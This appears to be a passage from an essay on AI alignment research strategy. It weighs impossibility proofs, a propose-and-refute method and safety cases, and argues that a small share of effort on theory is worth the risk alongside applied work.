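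Seeking an impossibility proof first is clearly best only if the requirements are provably infeasible, and even then the propose-and-refute method could yield much of the same information. Finding an obstruction early would give governments more time to prepare, which is a good reason to start looking now, but other work should continue in the meantime because a proof may never be found.

Propose-and-refute is the only one of the three that aims directly at a method meeting all the requirements. Its weakness is that a theoretical success could arrive too late for developers to use if powerful AI is only a few years away. Christiano expects that even a really good algorithm on paper would need more applied work than theoretical work, "by orders of magnitude".

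Safety cases are more useful in the short term, because developers can start with the evidence they have. But a developer that relied only on safety cases might never learn whether its rising costs came from a fundamental limit or from poor methods. It therefore makes sense to work on theory too, while most people work on systems that exist or will exist soon. If applied work eventually takes a hundred times as much effort as theory, theory will account for only about 1% of the total. The inconclusive years Shah describes would then waste a few researchers' time, which is worth risking for a reasonable chance of finding a method or learning why there isn't one.
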